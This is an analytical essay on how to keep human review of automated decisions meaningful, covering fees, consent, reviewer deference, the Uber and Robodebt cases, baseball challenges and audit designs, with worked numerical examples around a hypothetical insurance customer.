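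A fee can instead target those who send requests in bulk. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and insurers, is free for consumers. In April 2025 it began charging claims companies and other professional representatives £250 per case after their first ten cases in a year, and it refunds £175 if the complaint succeeds. Suppose a claims company earns £300 from each success and nothing from a failure. It needs a chance of success above 53% to profit from a case, even before counting its own costs. The company can assess many cases and spread the risk across them, as the Texas school districts do, so a fee should screen its cases better than it screens Dana's.

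But the ombudsman's charge doesn't apply to a consumer who writes a complaint with a chatbot. If AI replaces claims companies, more complaints will come from people who pay nothing. The ombudsman would then have to find another way to handle the complaints, or charge the consumers it set out to protect.

Employment tribunals have tried to discourage weak requests without charging a fee. Dino (2026), in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*, reports new guidance stressing how strong a case must be to get interim relief, an urgent order that can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the hearing. A worker with a strong case can meet that standard even with no money, but a judge still has to read the application to see whether it does.

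### Choosing a cheaper machine

The remaining argument for charging is that human review costs money, some people would rather have the money, and an adult who understands the trade should be free to make it. On this view, Dana's insurer should be able to offer a lower price to customers who accept the software's decision as final.

Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 for a policy with a right to free human review and $975 for one without it. It could equally advertise the policy at $975 and charge $25 extra for the right to review. Customers would pay the same amounts for the same things. A discount for giving up human review is therefore a surcharge for keeping it, although it sounds more generous, and a regulator that bans one but allows the other changes only how insurers describe their prices.

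Here Dana decides whether to give up the right to review when she buys the policy, whereas in the original example she pays the $25 fee after she has seen the surcharge and suspects a mistake. If the insurer has 500,000 customers and wrongly surcharges 5,000 of them a year, her chance of a wrong surcharge is 1% a year. If reviewers correct 60% of errors, the right to review a $100 surcharge is worth at most 60 cents a year to her, so she should give it up for a $1 discount.

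Nearly every customer could reason this way, and each would be right about their own interests. The insurer would then get almost no requests, and a fault such as the mix-up of names could go on for years. The $1 discount compensates Dana for the protection she gives up, but not for the value her request would have had for other customers. Customers who most need the money would be the most likely to take the discount, so faults that mainly affect poorer people would be the hardest to find.

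The right to review is worth more when more is at stake. If the same 1% chance of error applied to an insurer's refusal to pay a $50,000 fire claim, the right would be worth up to $300, and a customer offered a $25 discount to give it up should refuse. But to know that, she would need the insurer's error rate, which the insurer may not have measured and has little reason to disclose when offering the discount.

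In the EU, the offer would probably fail for decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR covers, because people keep the right to human intervention even if they consent to automation.

Vos would allow more room for choice, at least between businesses. In *AI in Arbitration* (2026), he considers companies that agree to let a machine settle their disputes instead of a human arbitrator. He thinks money will probably decide the matter and some companies will pick the cheapest option, but this doesn't unduly worry him. Companies can already choose which law applies and who decides their disputes.

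He treats courts differently, arguing that no court should impose a machine's judgment on people without their "fully informed consent", and that replacing human judges would in any case need legislation. He also doubts that a machine could count as the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he acknowledges that others disagree.

Consent may mean little if the human alternative is bad enough. Vos imagines people choosing an automated decision in minutes, at little or no cost, over a wait of months or years for a judge. A worker owed £500 and facing a queue of 70,000 claims might choose the machine without trusting it. If the decision-maker runs both options, as an insurer does, it can also make the machine more attractive by letting the queue for a human grow.

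Briggs guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they could lose their home or their children. He bases this on discussions from a decade ago, not a survey. His guess fits the arithmetic above, in which people lose little by giving up review when the sum is small and a lot when it is large. It also suggests that charging the same price for human review of every decision would be a mistake.

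### When the company makes the choice

Consumers may not get to choose whether a human decides their dispute. In the United States, many companies require customers in their contracts to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, cites a finding that 81% of the hundred largest American companies had such clauses in consumer contracts. He argues that companies could use the same clauses to require an AI arbitrator, which customers would agree to by accepting the terms, probably without reading them.

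Companies have a particular reason to want AI arbitrators because the company, not the customer, typically pays the arbitrator. Since 2019, lawyers have filed thousands of individual claims at once against some companies, which then faced millions of dollars in arbitrators' fees. An AI arbitrator would remove most of that cost, but also the pressure the cost puts on companies to treat their customers better.

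Horton thinks federal law may not protect clauses that require an AI arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes courts enforce agreements to arbitrate, but he reads "arbitration" in the Act to mean a decision by a person. If he is right, the Act would not force courts to uphold these clauses, and each state could decide for itself. Courts may not accept this reading.

An existing service suggests that people can pay less and still have a human review the decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents. The software summarises the claims and evidence, the parties check the summaries, and the software then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews each draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. Both sides must agree to use the service; otherwise, they get ordinary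 arbitration.

The association advertises savings of 35% to 45%, and decisions that come 20% to 25% sooner, for a service that still includes a human. The association sells this service, and its figures are for simple cases. If they hold, the parties to an arbitration that would normally cost $10,000 would save $3,500 to $4,500. An insurer that offers customers a discount for going without a human should therefore have to show how much of the saving comes from removing the reviewer, and how much it could have made by giving the reviewer better software.

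The parties give up the chance to see the software's analysis of the key issues and its draft award. If the human arbitrator signs a draft containing a mistake, the parties can't tell whether the arbitrator considered the point and agreed or missed it.

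## Whether the review is real, and what few requests hide

Suppose Dana asks for her review, attaches the letter from her previous insurer and waits a month. The insurer replies that an employee has checked her premium and found it correct. The employee may have compared the letter with the accident on her record and found a good reason to reject it. Or they may have opened the file, seen that the surcharge matched the software's risk score, and closed it ten seconds later. Dana gets the same reply in both cases, and the insurer counts both as human reviews.

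### What makes a review genuine

The table compares the ICO's draft criteria for a reviewer with the definition of "meaningful human review" in Colorado's law.

| Test | Colorado's law | The ICO's draft guidance | How Dana's review could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Has discretion and authority to alter it | Staff can add a note to her file but can't change a price |
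| Evidence | Considers relevant, available primary evidence | Considers the system's data and whatever the person sends | The reviewer never opens the letter |
| Training | Has training in conducting the review | Has training in the system's limits and risks, including bias | The reviewer doesn't know that the software can confuse two people with the same name |
| Information about the output | Knows its purpose, limits, kinds of input and main factors | Has all the relevant data and original facts | The screen shows "high risk" and no reasons |
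| Independence from the software | Doesn't default to its output | Doesn't carry out a token review | The reviewer upholds any surcharge that fits the score |
| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A manager expects 100 reviews a day |

Crenshaw read the Colorado statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with the power to override the decision. Such a reviewer could still ignore the letter, but the definition goes further and requires the reviewer to consider it if it is "available". That word leaves room for argument. If Dana mentions the letter but can't get it in time, the insurer could call it unavailable, even though the reviewer might be able to get it with one phone call.

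Neither list includes the time a reviewer has for each case, and the other tests depend on it. If it takes 12 minutes to read Dana's file and check it against the letter, one employee can do 40 proper reviews in an eight-hour day. A manager who expects 100 allows less than five minutes for each. If the patients suing Cigna are right, its doctors had authority and medical training but spent about a second on each refusal.

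A regulator can check reviewers' authority and training from job descriptions and staff records. Deference to the software is harder to detect, because a reviewer who upholds 97% of surcharges may be careless, or the software may be good. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority proposed requiring that reviewers have real power to overrule an algorithm and use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). An insurer could test whether its reviewers overrule the software when they should by planting known mistakes in a few files and counting how many they catch.

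### Uber's absent and symbolic reviewers

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It handled the case for the whole EU because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the ruling to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority didn't have to decide whether human checks at Uber were good enough.

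Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent removal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily, and the authority hasn't published a total. Uber told a Dutch news site that it *no longer* removes drivers permanently by software alone, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026). This suggests that it once did, contrary to its other statement, though the wording may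 be a journalist's.

In an earlier case, drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud went to court for the data behind the decisions. Uber answered that its risk team in Cracow had investigated every case by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that these checks were much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers, and the court could point to no case in which the team had used a conversation with a suspended driver to decide whether to remove them. Uber had also told the drivers that its decision was final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account.

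The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that six months later another Dutch court found Uber had failed to comply and awarded €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case, complains in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied more detail about the human checks but nothing useful about the software. A driver can't rebut an accusation of fraud without knowing which trips looked fraudulent.

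*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that good oversight depends both on the official's judgement and on whether the person affected has room to understand and question the decision. On that view, a more careful team in Cracow wouldn't have been enough if it still never spoke to drivers. Speaking to drivers can also bring out facts missing from the file. For example, a driver accused of taking a detour to inflate the fare may know that the police had closed the road.

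### Do reviewers defer to the software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes as the policies require. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look safe and shifting blame to front-line staff. He proposes that public bodies show that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

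Most experiments on this question test human involvement, in which a person sees the machine's advice and then decides. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants read a defendant's file before trial, with or without a computer-generated risk score. They anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The same book cites a 1999 flying experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves.

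Professionals in real jobs seem to defer less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, finds no sign in the available evidence that they rely too heavily on risk scores. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, giving a judge the score made no detectable difference to the main outcomes. The trial could still have missed a modest effect, probably anything under about four percentage points if half the cases had a score and the outcomes occurred about 30% of the time. Judges are also unusually independent, and nobody at Dana's insurer has a judge's job security.

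*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from an American child welfare agency, where a software fault displayed wrong risk scores to the staff who screened calls. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the call and the family's records, whereas volunteers in laboratory studies usually have little besides the score. This suggests that a reviewer with separate evidence is more likely to catch a mistake. If so, Dana's letter could matter as much as the reviewer's training.

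Office routines can undo that advantage. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to public caseworkers, who have the final say. A staff member at a civil society organisation pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they depart from the recommendation. This is one person's concern, not a measurement, but such a rule could limit how many decisions reviewers overturn. Suppose an insurance reviewer needs five minutes to uphold a surcharge and 25 to overturn one, because overturning requires a report. To finish 40 cases in eight hours, the reviewer can overturn at most 14. If two-thirds of the requests involve errors, as in the earlier example, about 27 of the 40 customers should win.

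*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists remedies, including making reviewers give reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing. Upholding a decision would then take about as much work as overturning it. Another remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the software's output. Dana's notice already reveals the surcharge, but the insurer could give a reviewer her record and the letter without the risk score, and ask which accidents are hers.

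Deference also affects how many people ask. If it halved the share of errors that reviewers correct, Dana's chance of success would drop to 20%, which is too low to justify requesting even a free review. People who hear that reviews are a formality may be sensible not to ask for one.

### Who gains when a review fails

Dana's insurer is judging a dispute to which it is a party. If it upholds the surcharge, it keeps her $100. A plain $25 fee doesn't change this incentive, because the insurer keeps the fee whether she wins or loses. A refundable fee makes asking for review safer for Dana, but it also gives the insurer more reason to reject her. The insurer keeps the $25 only if she loses, so rejecting her is worth $125. Compensation would have the same drawback. If review were free but the insurer had to refund the surcharge and pay the customer another $50 for every error it admitted, it would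 save $150 by rejecting her.

Such payments make more sense when someone outside the insurer decides the dispute. They give the insurer a reason to get its surcharges right in the first place, and the outside reviewer saves nothing by ruling against Dana. But outside reviewers can have financial interests too. Users choose which settlement body hears their dispute with a platform, and the platform pays for each case, so a body that wants more work could be tempted to favour users.

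A plain fee gives the insurer a financial reason to review quickly. If the fee is $25, the insurer loses $35 on a careful review that costs $60 in staff time, but makes $20 on a glance at the screen that costs $5.

There is no good evidence that fees make reviewers harsher. Texas keeps $50 whenever a rescored test stays the same, and the success rate of requests fell as their number tripled, but the later requests probably included weaker cases. The state also raised 27,200 pupils' scores on its own initiative, without charging a fee, which an agency trying to avoid admitting mistakes would be unlikely to do.

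The amount in dispute probably influences a decision-maker more than the fee does. Outside reviewers in four American states reversed 46% of the health insurance refusals that reached them, and most of those patients had presumably already lost an appeal to the insurer. Insurers may be reluctant to rule against themselves, but patients and doctors also often send new evidence at the later stage, which could explain some reversals. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most refusals that patients appeal, even though they then have to pay for the treatment. Any refusals they uphold go automatically to an outside reviewer.

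Admitting why a decision was wrong can cost much more than correcting it. If the insurer tells Dana that its software mixed up names, the other 400 people affected may want their money back too, which would come to $40,000. The insurer can avoid this by sending Dana $100 as a gesture of goodwill. She then has her money, but the insurer has no record of an error and the software keeps mixing people up.

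### How a fault stays hidden

A request leads to a software repair only if someone affected notices the decision and asks for a review, the reviewer finds the error, and the insurer passes it on to people who can fix the cause. Many people never ask for a review. In a survey the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five people didn't know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reported. A suspended driver at least knows that something has happened, but a job applicant filtered out by software may think that a manager preferred someone else.

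The table shows the chance that a fault is discovered. It assumes that customers decide independently whether to ask for a review, that reviewers find 60% of the errors they see, and that engineers repair the fault once they hear of a single case.

| People affected | Uptake | Chance that anyone asks | Chance of repair if reviewers pass on every error | Chance of repair if they pass on one in ten |
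|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | Over 99% | 99% | 38% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 55% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 99% | 92% | 21% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 21% | 2% |

A fault that hits 400 people will almost certainly produce a request even if only 2% of them ask, so low uptake hides small faults but not necessarily large ones. If reviewers pass on every error they find instead of one in ten, the chance of repair rises as much as it would if ten times as many people asked, and the insurer can arrange this without persuading more customers to ask.

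The chances are worse if the people affected are unlikely to complain. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 customers Dana's insurer wrongly surcharges live in prosperous suburbs, where 8% ask for a review, and 4,000 live in poorer districts, where 0.5% do. The insurer receives 80 requests from the suburbs and 20 from the poorer districts. A manager who looks only at requests will conclude that the software has a problem with suburbs, and will have the engineers work on that first. If the engineers then use the corrected cases to retrain the software, it will learn mostly from its mistakes about suburban customers.

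Customers don't request reviews of mistakes in their favour, however much those mistakes cost. If the software undercharges another 5,000 drivers by $100 each, the insurer loses $500,000, and other customers may pay for it through higher premiums. An insurer that judged its software by the number of complaints could get a perfect record by surcharging nobody. Requests to rescore the Texas tests also fail to reveal scores that are too high. A rescored essay can't lose points, and a district has no reason to spend $50 questioning a score that looks too generous, so an engine that gave every pupil full marks would probably attract no requests.

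An institution can sometimes discover its mistakes without requests for review. A bank that lends to someone who can't repay finds out when the payments stop. It never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but requests for review can give it some information about those refusals. No later event reveals a wrong essay score as clearly as missed payments reveal a bad loan.

A law can also give other people a reason to complain. If a platform wrongly leaves up an abusive post, the person who wrote it won't complain, but under the EU's Digital Services Act the person who reported it can. Such disputes made up about two-fifths of eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe. This works because other people can see the post, whereas nobody outside the insurer can see that Dana's neighbour pays too little.

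### When a few cases change the rule

A handful of requests can be enough to change a rule for everyone. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, this failed at first and later succeeded. From 2016, government software took the annual income of people on benefits from tax records, spread it evenly across the year, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work and claimed benefits for the other six, the software calculated that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported nothing. It then treated some of her benefits as a debt.

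People could ask for a free review and then go to a tribunal. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings of this kind. The people who brought those cases got their remedy, but the government kept sending debts to others for more than two years. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month, and in 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. The main objection was much the same as in 2017, but this case was public and the government could no longer treat it as one person's problem.

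The Uber case also began with relatively few people. In 2020, a French human rights organisation complained to CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers. The complaint led to three Dutch fines totalling about €1.1 billion, and Uber is contesting all three. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. If the conduct ended in 2022, the fine four years later can't have caused this, although the investigation may have contributed. The drivers didn't each have to work out how Uber's software operated or pay a lawyer to deal with regulators in two countries. But the fines don't compensate them for lost income, and Sterling reports that a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

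## Designs that keep human review in use

An organisation can complain on behalf of the people affected, as one did for the Uber drivers. This is one of several ways to get wrong decisions to a human reviewer without leaving all the work to the person affected. The table gives an example of each and the kind of evidence behind it. An operating record shows that a design can run in practice, but without a comparison group it can't show how many errors would have been found anyway.

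| Design | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-step request in the decision notice | Nearly completed forms for Dallas homeowners | Randomised trials, on property tax |
| Refundable fee with a hardship waiver | Outside review of refused health care in some US states | Operating record |
| Decision-maker pays for each case | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Long operating record |
| Limited challenges, kept when they succeed | Baseball in 2026 | One season; only an idea for decisions like Dana's |
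| Requests by representatives | Union-run centre for Seattle drivers | Evaluation without a comparison group |
| Automatic referral | Texas school essays | Operating record |
| Random audit | US Board of Veterans' Appeals | Random comparison, which found no gain in accuracy |
| One correction for all similar cases | UK motor finance | Scheme published in 2026 |
| Published uptake and overturn rates | EU settlement bodies | Operating record |

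### A request inside the decision notice

Dana's renewal notice could list the accidents behind her premium, each with a button marked "This isn't mine". Clicking it would start a review, and a member of staff would ask her for the letter or get it from her old insurer.

The best evidence for this design comes from the Dallas property tax letters, where adding a nearly completed form and an argument roughly doubled the effect of instructions alone. The later chatbot trial in the same county suggests that help should come with the decision. Holz and colleagues mailed 45,200 postcards and recruited 645 households (1.4%) to their website. Some of the others presumably had no interest in appealing, but many people who need help will not get it if they have to look for it.

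The wording of a notice also affects whether people ask for review. *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) reports another experiment on property tax appeals, in which information about the expected financial gain affected whether people appealed, but information about how many comparable households appeal had no effect. Dana may therefore be more likely to ask for a review if the notice tells her that a successful one would save her $100 than if it tells her that a tenth of customers ask.

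When Uber or Lyft blocks a driver in Washington State for three days or more, its notice must give the reason, the internal policy the driver broke and the contact details of a union-run centre that can represent the driver in an appeal, according to the state Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*.

AEI's *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* goes further and proposes that the valuation software fill in the appeal form, with comparable sales attached. This would spare owners most of the work. But the software can only attach evidence it already has, so a similar program at Dana's insurer wouldn't include the letter from her previous insurer.

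When asking is this easy, people will also request reviews of correct decisions, and the insurer has to pay for those reviews. The insurer also writes the notice, so it can hide the button on page four. If Dana clicks without giving evidence, the reviewer may only reread the same incorrect file, so the notice should ask her what is wrong.

### A refundable fee with a hardship waiver

If a decision-maker does charge for review, the American rules on outside review of health insurance refusals are a reasonable model. They cap the fee at $25 and include a refund, a hardship waiver and a yearly limit. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Costs of Arbitration* (2024), which divides costs differently, a consumer pays up to $225 to file a dispute, and the business pays $375 to file, $1,400 for case management, $500 for a hearing and $300 an hour for the arbitrator. If the arbitrator spends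 five hours on a case with a hearing, the business pays $3,775, about 17 times the consumer's maximum fee.

The consumer's $225 share is still too high for small disputes. Consumers don't normally get it back if they win, so it makes no sense to pay it to contest a $100 surcharge.

Consumers in California and New Jersey who earn less than three times the federal poverty guideline can get the association's fees waived by declaring their income under oath. This kind of waiver removes the fee but adds a step that can deter people, and in the UK's employment tribunals far fewer claimants got a waiver than officials had expected. An insurer could instead waive the fee automatically for customers it already knows have low incomes, though that would miss people whose circumstances have just changed.

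### The decision-maker pays for each case

Under the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget*, consumers pay nothing to bring a complaint to the UK ombudsman. The financial firm pays £680 for each complaint, and firms together pay a levy of £86 million. Each firm gets a £2,000 allowance, so it pays a total of £40 in case fees for its first three cases.

A firm normally owes the £680 fee whether it wins or loses, which gives it a reason to settle complaints itself. Suppose a customer claims £700 and the firm has a 90% chance of winning. Defending the case costs £680 plus a one-in-ten chance of paying the £700, or £750 on average, so it is cheaper to pay the customer at once. The fee encourages firms to correct their mistakes, but also to give in to some people with weak cases.

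Some firms object to paying the full case fee even when they settle a complaint early, according to MoneyAge's *Financial Ombudsman Service consults on changing case fee structure*. The Financial Ombudsman Service plans to base the fee on how far a complaint gets, starting in 2027/28, if the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the firms, approves. That would give firms more reason to settle early.

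A more serious weakness is that the firm saves £680 each time a customer gives up before reaching the ombudsman, so the fee may reward vague letters as well as good decisions. Charging the decision-maker therefore works best when someone else controls how easy it is to ask for a review.

The service received 305,900 complaints in 2024/25 and forecast 210,000 for the following year. It attributes the fall to a charge on professional representatives and to a planned compensation scheme for motor finance. Because the two overlapped, the totals don't show how much each contributed.

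### Challenges that run out only when they fail

In Major League Baseball, a human umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike. Since the start of the 2026 season, a camera system has checked the call if the batter, pitcher or catcher asks. Here a machine reviews a human's decision, the reverse of Dana's case, but human review could ration requests in the same way. Under the rules in Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A failed challenge takes away a chance to make another later in the game, so the penalty is the same for rich and poor teams.

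Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports 10,557 challenges over the season, of which 5,686 succeeded. At that success rate, a team that kept challenging would average about 4.3 challenges before running out, but teams made about 2.2 a game. They seem to have been selective, partly because they might need a challenge later.

Although 54% of challenges succeeded, the umpires' error rate was far lower. Players challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls in the first three weeks, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, so challenges changed about 1.4% of calls.

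Players also behaved roughly as Dana's formula predicts. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers games through mid-June, shows success rates between 51% and 57% in most situations but 46.5% when the most was at stake. When there is more to gain, a challenge makes sense even with a lower chance of success.

An equal allowance of challenges doesn't produce equal results if some people are better at using it. Catchers, who crouch behind the plate and probably have the best view, succeeded in 59% of their challenges, compared with 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. Teams also differed, with Cincinnati finishing the season 16.8 runs ahead from challenges and Cleveland 13.4 runs behind.

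Dana's insurer could give every customer two free review requests a year and deduct one only when a request fails. Dana has one surcharge to dispute, so the limit wouldn't affect her, while a firm submitting hundreds of weak requests would quickly run out. The limit would be harder on people who face many decisions. Suppose a platform with the same limit wrongly refuses to pay a rider ten times, and its reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see. The rider would get about five reviews on average before running out of requests, despite being right every time. A limit is easier to accept in baseball because its cameras give a result within seconds and rarely make a mistake large enough to matter.

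### Requests by unions and other representatives

A representative can learn the procedure once and use it for hundreds of people. In 2021 Seattle gave rideshare drivers a right to challenge the loss of their accounts, with help from a centre run by the Drivers Union. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluated this system using 1,420 cases. About 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*).

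The 80% figure is not an error rate, because more than half of the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scan of a document instead of the original, which a driver can fix without showing that the company made a mistake. Lyft objected that the study ignored drivers who used the company's own review process. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many drivers would have returned if the union hadn't helped. Uber said people control its account deactivation process, so the evidence is only indirect for automated decisions.

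The help was slow and expensive. Drivers who got their accounts back waited a median of 111 days. Assuming a driver would have earned $150 a day, five days a week, that is nearly $12,000 in lost income. The union's contract was worth $5 million over 18 months, according to Team Teresa, a local politician's website. That comes to about $3,500 a case, though the true cost per case was lower because the money also paid for other services to drivers.

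Washington State has since replaced the city's centre with a statewide one, also run by the Drivers Union. But the statewide centre doesn't cover deactivations over alleged fraud, which was the accusation in the Amsterdam case against Uber. So the drivers who most need someone to demand the evidence may have no representative under this scheme.

Representatives can have their own conflicts of interest. In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* contrasts this with a survey in which 95% of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed were still locked out. The guild disputes the survey. A critic in Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* calls the guild "Uber-funded" and likens it to a company union. Both figures could be accurate,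 because the guild counts only cases it chose to open and the survey may have reached mainly drivers who were still angry. But if Uber funds the guild, the guild has a reason to avoid the cases that would most embarrass Uber.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive could spread this design much more widely. It lets workers' representatives request reviews where national law allows, and gives them detailed information about the software. It also requires platforms to provide a private channel where workers can contact their representatives and one another, so riders with the same problem can find each other. Most riders can't yet rely on national laws putting these rights into effect, because only four of the 27 member states met the December deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays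 on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having met it.

### Referral by rule, and random audits

A rule for automatic referral can depend on how much is at stake or on how unsure the software is. Texas sends essays to human scorers when the software's confidence is low, and Medicare Advantage plans must forward for review every refusal they uphold on appeal. Neither referral depends on whether the pupil or patient knows about review.

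A threshold based on stakes is easy to check but also easy to avoid. If the insurer refers surcharges above $500 to human review, it can set many of them at $499. A threshold based on confidence can miss errors in the data, because the same software produces both the decision and the confidence value. If the insurer's system attaches another driver's accident to Dana's file, it can rate her as high-risk with high confidence, because the data in her file support that rating.

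In a random audit, staff recheck a sample in which every decision has the same chance of selection, however confident the software or the customer is. States do this every month for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. They include refusals that nobody appealed, and count overpayments as well as underpayments. The same method would find the undercharged drivers at Dana's insurer, who will never ask for a review.

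Whether an audit corrects anything depends on the auditors. The random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals made no measurable difference. An insurer's auditors may hesitate to report faults that would cost their employer money. To address this problem, the European Union's Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated decisions from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job. Platforms must evaluate the effects of these decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, but they don't have to use a random sample.

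### One correction for everyone, and public figures

When one customer's request exposes a fault, the insurer can search its records for other customers affected by the same fault. In the mix-up of names, checking 400 files at $20 each would cost $8,000 and return $40,000 to customers who may never have noticed the error.

The UK is trying this on a large scale in motor finance, after complaints about commission that lenders paid to car dealers. The Financial Ombudsman Service expected to have about 92,900 of these cases waiting by the spring of 2026. On 30 March, the Financial Conduct Authority published a compensation scheme that lenders must apply to their own customers. The ombudsman had been planning for 7,000 new motor finance complaints in 2026/27, down from 24,500 the year before, because it expected lenders to settle most cases themselves. It warned that the number could be much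 higher if lenders ignored the scheme or explained their decisions badly.

The scheme was also slow to start. The FCA paused the handling of some complaints in January 2024, so people with good cases waited more than two years for a rule that would cover everyone. An insurer should avoid this delay by paying Dana her $100 without waiting to find the other 400.

Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform must correct any decision that infringes a worker's rights and, if appropriate, change the software or stop using it. The directive doesn't explicitly require the platform to look for other workers already harmed by the same fault. But the duty to correct a decision doesn't depend on a request, so a union could argue that a platform that knows about the fault must find those workers.

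Publishing uptake and overturn rates lets outsiders see whether anyone uses a right to review. According to the European Commission, platform settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act report each year to the national authorities that certified them on the number of disputes, their outcomes and how long they took. An overturn rate is easy to misread, however, because an insurer can lower it by sending goodwill payments before a reviewer records an error. The figures are more useful if they include the total number of decisions, the number of requests, the number of cases that ended in a payment without a ruling, and the error rate from a random audit.

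People can also use published results to judge their own chances. Baseball publishes unusually detailed results, including success rates for individual players. Challenges rose from 3.8 a game in March to 4.6 in the first half of June, while the success rate went from 54% to 56%. The extra challenges were evidently no weaker than the earlier ones, though players may have learned from practice rather than from the published results.

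### Four designs on the same 100,000 decisions

The next table compares paid requests for review, free requests, referral and random audits. Every figure is an assumption. Software makes 100,000 decisions against people, and 5,000 of them are wrong. Each review costs $20, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see and never reverse a correct decision. People who suffered an error are no more likely to request a review than anyone else.

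| Design | Reviews | Errors that reviewers see | Errors corrected | Cost of reviews | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged request, used by 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | $20,000 | $667 |
| Free one-step request, used by 10% | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | $200,000 | $667 |
| Referral of the riskiest 10%, which hold 40% of the errors | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | $200,000 | $167 |
| Random audit of 2% | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | $40,000 | $667 |

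Referral does best because it is the only one of these designs that picks cases better than chance. Making requests free corrects ten times as many errors as charging for them, at the same cost per correction. If the charge is $25, refunded to people who win, the 970 who lose pay a total of $24,250, so the decision-maker makes a small profit and leaves 4,970 errors uncorrected.

The audit corrects few errors, but it lets the decision-maker estimate how many there are. Reviewers would reverse about 3% of the sample. Allowing for chance, the reversal rate across all 100,000 decisions would probably be between 2.25% and 3.75%. If the decision-maker has planted known mistakes and found that reviewers catch 60% of them, it can estimate that roughly 4% to 6% of its decisions are wrong. It can't get that estimate from requested reviews, because nobody knows how the people who ask differ from those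 who don't.

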